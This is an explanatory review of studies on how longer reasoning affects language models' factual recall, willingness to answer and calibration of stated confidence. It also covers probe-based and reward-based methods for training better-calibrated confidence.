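Gemini 2.5 was a partial exception on accuracy. Both Gemini models' accuracy on SimpleQA rose by over 6 points when their budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but a further increase to 2,048 did not help. At the smallest budget, they often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rise in wrong answers is therefore harder to interpret, since some of its "I don't know" responses at that budget came from unfinished reasoning.

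### More answers to questions the model had declined

To find out where the additional wrong answers came from, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort. On SimpleQA, the model had declined to answer 95% of them at low effort and had answered the other 5% correctly.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has no setting for reasoning effort, so the researchers lengthened its reasoning traces by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. As its average trace grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by more than 12 percentage points. Of the questions it no longer got wrong after two extensions, it declined to answer 88.8% and answered only 11.2% correctly. Grok-3 mini also gave fewer wrong answers at higher effort, and it declined 93.1% of the questions it no longer got wrong. Even with longer traces, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B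 gave more wrong answers than Qwen3-8B.

These percentages are less surprising than they look, because a model either answers a question correctly, answers it wrongly or declines it. A small model answers few SimpleQA questions correctly, so when its number of wrong answers changes, most of the change will come from questions it starts or stops declining. The figures show that accuracy hardly changed, but not why one model became more willing to answer and another less.

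When the prompt did not mention declining to answer, the share of wrong answers was much higher. It exceeded 90% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it did not consistently fall with longer thinking.

How a model uses extra computation also matters. Zhao and colleagues also sampled up to 15 separate traces per question and took the most common response. This reduced wrong answers in all five models, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The reduction again came mostly from declining to answer. Separate traces can disagree, whereas a single long trace tends to build on what the model has already written.

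### How a guess becomes a memory

Zhao and colleagues read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces to see why it answered more questions at high effort. One question was about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence association. At low effort, the model listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possible years, expressed uncertainty, and declined to answer.

At high effort, the model first considered 2008 and 2004, then wrote that he had been recognised "maybe in 2005". It went on to produce a sentence it had supposedly read about the 2005 award, followed by an imagined line on his CV and an imagined entry on the association's website, which it used as further evidence. It wrote several times that it was not certain, but eventually wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that answer, although the correct year was 1993.

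The trace also contains an invented fact that ruled out the right answer. Early on, the model wrote that the fellowship had started in 2001, so it never considered 1993. Its later checks couldn't correct this because they all drew on the same faulty memory.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed something similar when asked the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006. With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, it ran out of tokens and declined to answer. With 512, its summarised reasoning listed CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents as sources for a figure of $2 million, although the model had no access to search. The correct amount was $3,000.

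A few examples can't show how common the pattern is, so the researchers also recorded where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces on SimpleQA. It first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, where it was also repeated more often afterwards. They conclude that the wrong answer appears earlier with more thinking, but this is true only as a share of the trace. The average trace was more than eight times as long at high effort, so 17.2% of a high-effort trace is about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of a low-effort one. The figures suggest that the model spent most of the additional thinking going back over an answer it had already proposed.

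Reasoning traces made R1-Distill-Qwen better calibrated on common facts, and much of the benefit came from exploring alternatives. The main difference in the high-effort traces may be that their extra length goes mostly into repeating one candidate. If so, they resemble the linear traces that left R1-Distill-Qwen as overconfident as it was with no trace.

### The information limit

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer thinking can't keep improving recall. They consider an *arbitrary fact*, which nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as a little-known person's birthday. The right answer $A$ to a question $c$ about such a fact is equally likely to be any of $m$ candidates, and the answers to other questions don't help identify it.

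Let $\hat{p}$ be the trained model, $T$ everything it writes while thinking, and $\hat{R}$ its final response. The model's weights may contain information about $A$ from training. While the model thinks, however, each new token depends only on the weights, the question, the preceding text and chance. The true answer has no other way to influence the trace. Information can therefore pass only along the chain

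$$A \rightarrow \hat{p} \rightarrow T \rightarrow \hat{R},$$

and a standard result, the data processing inequality, implies that no step can add any:

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;T\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The final response can't contain more information about the right answer than the weights do, however long the trace is. The same limit applies to a vote over many sampled traces.

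Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If the weights contain $b$ bits of information about the right answer, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{b + 1}{\log_2 m}.$$

With 1,024 candidates, identifying the right one takes 10 bits. If the weights contain 4 of those bits, accuracy can be at most (4 + 1)/10, or 50%. If they contain none, the formula still allows up to 10%, though a random guess is right about 0.1% of the time. The bound is loose, but it falls as the weights contain less information.

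The number of wrong answers also depends on how often a model chooses to answer. If a model can get at most 10% of a group of questions right and answers 60% of them, it must get at least 50% of the group wrong. Answering more of them then adds only wrong answers.

Few real questions have fully arbitrary answers. The year of an academic award, for instance, must fall within the person's career, and some years are more likely than others. Zhao and colleagues extend the bound to such cases, but it weakens as the answer becomes easier to guess.

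### Why thinking can still improve recall

The limit applies to the information in the weights, which can be much more than a model can recall without thinking, as the experiments on stored facts showed. Thinking can recover facts that a direct answer misses, so the theorem is compatible with GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubling when the researchers turned thinking on.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish *compute-limited* questions, where the model has the information but fails to use it, from *information-limited* ones, where it does not have enough. They suggest that a modest amount of thinking retrieves most of what a model has stored, and that further thinking retrieves little more. This would explain why accuracy rises at first and then levels off, and why the small Qwen3 models gained nothing on SimpleQA.

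However, a plateau does not prove that a model has reached its limit, because the theorem shows that a ceiling exists without giving its height. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall some facts it had stored, even with thinking on. A large model's accuracy may level off because longer traces retrieve stored facts poorly, in which case different training could improve it.

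Longer thinking can help more when the model can look up information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but accuracy did not change and the share of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

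The theorem does not imply that confidence must rise with longer thinking, so the overconfidence in gpt-oss-20b's long traces is a failure of the model. A model that has not stored an arbitrary fact could state a confidence close to zero and be well calibrated. To do so, it needs to detect that the fact is missing, which is information about its own weights rather than about the answer. Thinking can provide this information, for example when repeated attempts to recall a name produce a different one each time.

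### Thinking budgets and experts' confidence

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) measures how well models can guess experts' confidence in a claim, so its apparent evidence that longer thinking causes overconfidence is not about models' confidence in their own answers. Models received statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and had to guess whether scientists had rated their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. A second task asked how firmly experts had classified 1,053 substances and exposures as causing cancer.

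The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash budgets from 0 to 24,576 thinking tokens. On 300 climate statements, the model guessed 41.7% of the ratings correctly without thinking and 45.0% with a small budget of up to 192 tokens. Accuracy then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and recovered to 41.7% at the largest budget. On the cancer task, accuracy fell from 66.9% without thinking to 62.4% with thinking and stayed near that level.

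The model also overestimated the ratings, and did so more with some thinking than with none. On the climate statements, its average rating rose from 6% above the experts' without thinking to 21.3% above with 384 tokens of thinking. On the cancer task, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that larger reasoning budgets consistently impair calibration. The recovery in accuracy at large budgets doesn't fit that description well, and the initial gain of 3.3 points is only ten statements. More importantly, a model can overestimate how sure scientists are about a claim and still judge its own guesses accurately. A model that guesses "high" for a statement rated "medium" has made an error, but the researchers did not ask how confident it was in that guess. The results may reflect a general tendency for longer reasoning to make claims seem better supported.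 That would be relevant to stated confidence, but the study does not test it.

Search raised accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 45.0% to 88.3% for Flash. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC reports are public and print the rating right after each statement, so the models could have found the answers by searching. The result is consistent with the information limit but doesn't show much about how well models weigh evidence.

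### Forced extensions and naturally long traces

Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved over the course of a trace, so they tried to extend the improvement by adding "Wait" to the end of finished traces and letting the models continue for more rounds. This did not reliably improve calibration, and they conclude that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity.

Given this null result, steady improvement up to the natural end of a trace, as measured by cutting traces early, is no reason to expect more improvement beyond it. Early in a trace, the model is still proposing and rejecting candidate answers. By the time it stops, it has usually considered the ones it generates easily, and forcing it to continue may only make it recheck them.

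Forced extensions also differ from a high effort setting. Developers train models to use effort settings, while a model that has already finished may respond to "Wait" as a hint that its answer is wrong. This may explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined to answer more often after forced extensions while gpt-oss-20b answered more often at high effort, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Most of the other models they extended in the same way showed no clear trend.

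Zeng and colleagues compared longer and shorter traces produced under the same settings. They used science questions from GPQA and SuperGPQA rather than factual recall questions. Longer traces tended to have lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in R1. ECE showed no clear trend in traces of up to 10,000 tokens, but rose modestly beyond that length in the smaller models.

This result may be compatible with Mei and colleagues' finding that longer thinking raised confidence. The traces in this analysis come from different questions, and models usually think longer about harder ones, so low confidence after a long trace may just mean that the question was hard. The analysis doesn't show how confidence would have changed if the model had spent more or less time on the same question.

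### What each study compares

Only some of these results concern a model's stated confidence in its own answers, and fewer still concern rare facts.

| Study | What varied | Stated confidence in own answers | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Thinking off and on; low and high effort | No, only the decision to answer | Yes |
| Mei and colleagues | Low and high effort | Yes | Yes, in SimpleQA |
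| Lacombe and colleagues | Thinking budget, including zero | No, guesses at experts' ratings | No |
| Yoon and colleagues | Early and late in a trace; forced extension | Yes | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Long and short traces on different questions | Yes | No, in this analysis |

The evidence on rare facts mostly favours thinking over not thinking. Zhao and colleagues found that four of six models gave fewer wrong answers with thinking, and thinking lowered stated confidence in every Qwen3 model on the obscure Korean questions. Both findings have exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and EXAONE 4.0.

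The evidence that calibration improves over the course of a trace comes from Yoon and colleagues' tests, which used more common facts than SimpleQA does. Cutting SimpleQA traces short in the same way would show whether confidence falls as a model fails to recall an answer or rises as it repeats a guess. The trace about Mylopoulos suggests that confidence can rise, but this is a single example.

The evidence against high reasoning effort is strongest for wrong answers, which became more common in several of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The evidence that high effort raises stated confidence on rare facts comes from two models from early 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude's confidence rose only slightly.

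## What the stated number tracks, and training it to track correctness

A model's stated confidence may reflect how likely the model is to stick with its answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right, which is how readers take "90% confident". Many of the results so far fit the readers' interpretation poorly. On obscure facts, stated confidence fell much less than accuracy did, and in o3-mini it rose with reasoning effort on questions the model kept getting wrong. Kumaran (2026) tested the two interpretations against each other in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

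### Confidence and the later decision to answer

The test covered four reasoning models and four non-reasoning ones. Each model first answered a question. In a separate request, it saw the question and its answer again, along with its reasoning trace if it had written one, and picked one of ten labelled confidence bins. In a final request, it chose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The first two requests didn't mention this choice.

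Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same stated confidences. One measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The other measures how well they separate the answers a model later gave from those it withheld. The difference between them is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, stated confidence predicts the model's later choice better than it predicts correctness.

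For the reasoning models, $\Delta$ was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. The table shows two of the four question sets, SimpleQA with four answer options added and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard expert questions with open answers.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | AUROC, correctness / abstention | Last Exam accuracy | AUROC, correctness / abstention |
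|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.1% | 0.64 / 0.68 | 31.8% | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 81.2% | 0.54 / 0.69 | 8.8% | 0.62 / 0.79 |
| Kimi K2 Think | 74.3% | 0.57 / 0.69 | 19.5% | 0.62 / 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 63.7% | 0.67 / 0.75 | 7.0% | 0.59 / 0.83 |

The exception is Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, where it stated almost the same high confidence for every answer. Abstaining was only loosely related to correctness. On SimpleQA, for example, gpt-oss-120B withheld 30% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones.

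Reasoning did not narrow the difference. The median was 0.13 for the non-reasoning models, statistically indistinguishable from 0.16. Qwen3-235B was tested in both modes, and its ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.268 without thinking to 0.139 with it. But its accuracy rose by 16 points, more than the ECE fell, so its average stated confidence probably rose slightly, from about 92% to 95%. Its AUROC for correctness stayed close to chance in both modes.

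The answer options make this version of SimpleQA much easier than the original, because a model only has to recognise the right answer. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would rate answers they had to recall unaided.

### Abstention as a threshold on confidence

Stated confidence could still be an estimate of correctness when $\Delta$ is positive, because the model might abstain whenever its confidence is below some threshold. Suppose a model states 90%, 70% and 50% for ten answers each, is right exactly that often, and withholds every answer at 50%. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, because right and wrong answers often have the same stated confidence. The difference is 0.29, well above the median that Kumaran measured.

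To address this objection, Kumaran measured the evidence for each answer separately, using the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled on other questions to match accuracy. In the non-reasoning models, this measure separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. Kumaran then subtracted from each stated confidence the part that token probability could predict. The argument is that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome.

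The part of stated confidence that token probability could not predict was related to abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 across the eight combinations of non-reasoning model and question set, but not to correctness (0.49). In the reverse test, the part of token probability that stated confidence could not predict was related to both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

These results show that stated confidence and the later choice to answer or abstain share something unrelated to correctness, but not what it is. It could be a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of correctness, or an ordinary mistake in that estimate. A model that overrates a wrong answer would state high confidence in it and then give it to the user. If token probability did not contain the same mistake, the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain would predict abstention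 but not correctness, as in the test. Either way, a user can see high stated confidence in a wrong answer.

The test is also much weaker for reasoning models. By the end of a trace, a model has usually settled on an option and gives it a probability close to 1, so token probability no longer measures the evidence well. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both.

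Further evidence comes from probes that Kumaran trained on the activations of Gemma 4 31B, with thinking off, just after the model answered and before abstaining was mentioned. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether its answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. The two relied on almost unrelated patterns. Pushing the activations toward low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, even after Kumaran removed the part of the stated-confidence pattern shared with token probability.

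In their tests of longer thinking, Zhao, Hooi and Ng used declining to answer as a crude sign of low confidence. This has some support, because declining to answer and stating low confidence have a common source. But a prompt can change a model's threshold for answering, so the model may decline more or less often without any change in its confidence.

### Components that raise the number

Part of the problem may be a general upward bias in stated confidence that has little to do with the question. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such a bias in two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confident and wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one. They kept the cases in which this made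 the model less likely to state a high number, and traced which components of the network produced the difference.

Most of the effect came from a small group of components in the middle and later layers. These were largely the same on PopQA, Google search questions and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers damped ten of these components while the model stated its confidence. On PopQA, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.063 in Llama. The improvement was smaller on MMLU, about a third for Qwen and just over half for Llama.

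When the researchers completely overwrote the components in Llama, ECE on PopQA fell even further, to 0.018, but the Brier score was worse than with damping (0.161 against 0.146). This suggests that overwriting moved the stated confidence for most answers toward a single figure near the model's overall accuracy, making it somewhat less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Neither model was trained to reason, so the same components may not exist in reasoning models. But a push of this kind would explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's average confidence fell by only about 13 points between TriviaQA and SimpleQA. It would also mean that a better estimate might exist inside the model before the push takes effect.

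### A probe between the trace and the answer

Xi and colleagues found such an estimate in Qwen3-14B and the reasoning version of Ministral-3-8B, the two compact models that were very overconfident on rare facts. For each model, they trained a hidden-state probe, a logistic regression on the activations of a single layer (the 24th of 40 in Qwen and the 20th of 34 in Ministral). The activations came from the last token before the answer, when the reasoning trace is complete. They trained the probe on about 10,000 of the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, each marked right or wrong.

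The probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence across the two models and four question sets. These are its scores for Qwen3-14B. The probe was trained only on TriviaQA. NQ-open consists of questions that people typed into Google search.

| Question set | Accuracy | Probe ECE | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.015 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.014 | 0.913 |
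| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.078 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.075 | 0.704 |

The probe's ECE on SimpleQA Verified is less impressive than it looks, because a constant confidence of 7% would have had a lower ECE. The probe's average confidence could be as high as 14% (accuracy plus ECE), about twice the model's accuracy. A more informative measure is the AUROC, which at 0.704 is better than the 0.627 of stated confidence but far below the probe's AUROC on TriviaQA. Kumaran's correctness probe reached a similar level, 0.66, on SimpleQA with options. On obscure facts, the activations seem to contain only limited information about whether an answer is right, or at least little that a simple probe can read.

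The probe is also a poor way to choose among several answers to the same question. An ordinary AUROC compares answers across the whole question set, so a probe can score well just by separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers only within the same question, the AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral.

They also used the probe to pick one of 32 sampled answers to each question. On TriviaQA, its choice was right for 77.8% of the questions, while the most common answer was right for 77.1%. At least one of the 32 was right for 87.9%, so a better selection method could have gained up to about ten points. On SimpleQA Verified, the probe's choice was right for 7.4% of the questions and the most common answer for 7.7%, though at least one sample was right for 24.6%.

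A calibrated number can therefore help a user identify questions the model is unlikely to answer correctly, but it is little help in deciding which of two answers from the model to believe.

### Why rewarding right answers does not train the number

Even if the activations contain a better estimate than the model states, correctness-only reinforcement learning does not reward the model for stating it. Let $x$ be the question, $r$ the trace, $a$ the answer and $c$ the stated confidence, and let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is $z$, regardless of $c$.

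Training changes the model's weights so that rewarded outputs become more likely. For the tokens that state the confidence, the size of the change is the reward times the gradient of the log-probability $\log \pi(c \mid x,r,a)$. Once the model has written its answer, $z$ is fixed. Averaging over all the confidences it could state next gives

$$\sum_c \pi(c \mid x,r,a)\; z\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x,r,a) \;=\; z\,\nabla \sum_c \pi(c \mid x,r,a) \;=\; z\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0.$$

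Because the reward depends only on correctness, a right answer reinforces whichever confidence the model wrote, whether 60% or 95%, and these changes cancel out on average. Comparing each output's reward with its group's average, as DeepSeek did for R1, doesn't change this, because that average also depends only on correctness.

The number can still change as a side effect, since training alters the model's weights and the traces that come before the number. This may be how further training on mathematics lowered Skywork-OR1's confidence on SimpleQA by about 9 points, while training on code lowered DeepCoder's by only 2. The reward does not push these changes toward the right value.

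### A reward that includes confidence

A simple remedy is to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), in a method they call RLCR. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the reward as

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the reward is $1 - (1-c)^2$, and otherwise it is $-c^2$. The expected reward is therefore

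$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The last form shows both effects of the reward. The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when the model states the true probability, so that is always the best number to state. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 30% or 90% earns 0.27. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If the model states the true probability each time, an answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

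On rare facts, the penalty for overconfidence is large. A model that has a 7% chance of being right but states 78% confidence loses about half a point per question on average. Those figures are roughly the averages for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on SimpleQA. Stating 7% would score slightly above zero.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. This strategy can also pay off if the penalty has too much weight. With a weight of 3, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns at best 0.30 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.33 on average, while a certainly wrong answer at 0% earns 0. At a weight of 1 or less, the answer more likely to be right always earns more on average.

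A logarithmic penalty also makes the true probability the best number to state, but it penalizes uncertainty more heavily. Even at a weight of 1, an answer with a 10% chance of being right would earn about −0.23, so the certainly wrong answer would again earn a higher reward.

### Training needs examples of low confidence

The derivation shows which stated confidence gets the most reward, but a model trained by reinforcement learning can be rewarded only for numbers it tries. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Gemma4-E2B. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence was mostly high even when their answers were wrong.

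After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model kept using the same few confidence values but changed how often it gave each one, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Its confidence also varied too little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

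The reason lies in how the training updates depend on what the model already states. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward from the Brier penalty for stating it, and $J$ the average of that reward over everything the model might state. The gradient that makes $c_i$ more likely is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

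where $\eta_i$ is the score that the model converts into $\pi_i$. However good a value is, the update is tiny if the model almost never states it.

For example, suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being right and the model chooses between stating 10% and 90%. If it states 10% only once in fifty attempts, the gradient toward that value is 0.013. If it states each value half the time, the gradient is 0.16, about thirteen times as large. Training therefore corrects overconfidence most slowly where the model is most overconfident. This should matter a lot for rare facts, where almost every answer should get a number that the model hardly ever states, though Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and general reasoning.

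Their solution is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and calculate the share $q$ that are right. Each response then gets the target

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z.$$

If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a confidence target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%, so the average target across all its answers is still 40%. The researchers use the same number of examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns to state its confidence from all responses but learns reasoning only from correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR, this preparation improved both calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

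Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports a fine-tuning failure with a similar cause. The study used Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model that stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set each question's target confidence between 5% and 95%, based on how many of the ten were right. The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

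This training lowered the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly every question with a low target, so the model learned to write 95% regardless of the question.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But this experiment was not part of the registered plan, and accuracy was again about 7.5 points below its starting level. Almost all of the model's stated confidences were also either 5% or 95%. Its answers were correct 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The training targets probably contributed to this, because the model had got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 85% of the training questions.

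### Retraining a model on its own relabelled traces

Xi and colleagues used their probe to produce better training targets. Their method needs access to the model's activations only to build the training data. Afterwards, the model states the improved confidence by itself.

They first sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions and scored every response with the probe. They then replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, both after the answer and wherever the trace mentioned a figure, and left the rest of the text unchanged. For instance, Qwen3-14B answered that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and stated 85% confidence. The probe's score for this answer was 66.5%, so the researchers changed the figures in the trace and after the answer to 66 and left the wrong answer in place.

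Changing only the numbers can produce contradictory examples, such as a trace in which an answer is described as "definitely true" but given 35% confidence. The researchers therefore had a second model, Gemma 4 31B, rate how well each trace's wording fitted its new number. They kept one top-rated trace per question, reduced the set to 10,000 traces, and fine-tuned the base version of the same model on them. For Qwen, they tripled the weight of the final confidence tokens, because a few digits would otherwise have little effect on training compared with a long trace.

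The table below compares this method with alternatives for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns show averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA Verified, which the researchers did not use in training.

| Method | TriviaQA ECE | Unfamiliar sets: ECE | Unfamiliar sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original confidence, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
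| Trained on the share of right samples | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the average probe score per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Ministral-3-8B improved by a similar amount, with ECE on the unfamiliar sets falling from 0.634 to 0.140. The improvement came from the new confidence numbers. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on its own traces without relabelling them, ECE on those sets stayed at 0.522.

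Rescaling the original numbers worked very well on TriviaQA and much less well elsewhere. A correction learned on questions the model mostly gets right is too small for questions it mostly gets wrong. Correcting stated confidence this way therefore requires questions with known answers that are about as difficult as the ones the model will be asked.

The probe's average score per question was a better training target than separate scores for each answer, as expected, since the probe is weak at comparing answers to the same question. More surprisingly, the average score was also a better target than the share of sampled answers that were right, even though that share more accurately estimated how often the model would get a training question right.

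To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the two kinds of target. Training the model on the probe's ranking of the examples with the other method's values lowered ECE on the unfamiliar sets from 0.227 to 0.145, most of the way to 0.113. Using the probe's values with the other method's ranking did not help on those sets. They argue that this is probably because a model can learn to state what its activations already contain, but has to memorise any other differences question by question, and what it memorises does not carry over to new questions.

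ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final number with a Brier penalty, discriminated better than the probe-based methods on the unfamiliar sets, but its final number can disagree with the trace. About 22% of responses also gave a confidence inside the trace. Among those responses, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases after training with ConfTuner, compared with 0.1% after training on relabelled traces.

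The reasoning and the stated confidence could both follow from a general estimate of how hard the question is, so agreement between them does not prove that the reasoning determines the number. Calibration training made stated confidence less dependent on the reasoning in the small model that Yang and colleagues studied.

### Rare facts and consistent misconceptions

After this training, SimpleQA Verified was still the dataset on which the models' stated confidence was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-14B's ECE there fell from 0.661 to 0.113 and Ministral's from 0.761 to 0.155. Qwen was still overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 19% and an accuracy of 7.6%. Its AUROC rose only from 0.627 to 0.671, a change within the margin of error. Training had therefore brought Qwen's confidence closer to its low accuracy, but had hardly improved how well that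 confidence distinguished the few right answers from the rest. Ministral's AUROC improved more clearly, from 0.531, which is close to chance, to 0.674.

By contrast, on EntityQuestions, which mixes famous and obscure subjects, Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.881 and its ECE fell from 0.529 to 0.090.

Xi and colleagues repeated the training on MMLU and asked each test question four times, with the options in a different order each time. Training on probe scores lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.085 to 0.023. But when the model chose the same wrong answer in all four orders, average confidence stayed high for every source, ranging from 65% to 89%, with the probe at 67%.

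If a model has learned a false fact as firmly as a true one, its activations may not differ between the two, in which case a probe could not tell them apart. Sampling more answers would not expose the error either, because the samples would agree, and a longer reasoning trace would draw on the same false memory.

On a set of mathematics problems, the probe from the TriviaQA experiments still ranked right answers above wrong ones, but its percentages no longer matched accuracy. Training that corrects stated confidence on factual questions may therefore need to be repeated for other tasks. Xi and colleagues tested only two models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well their method would work on a full-size reasoning model, which can recall many more of the facts in SimpleQA.
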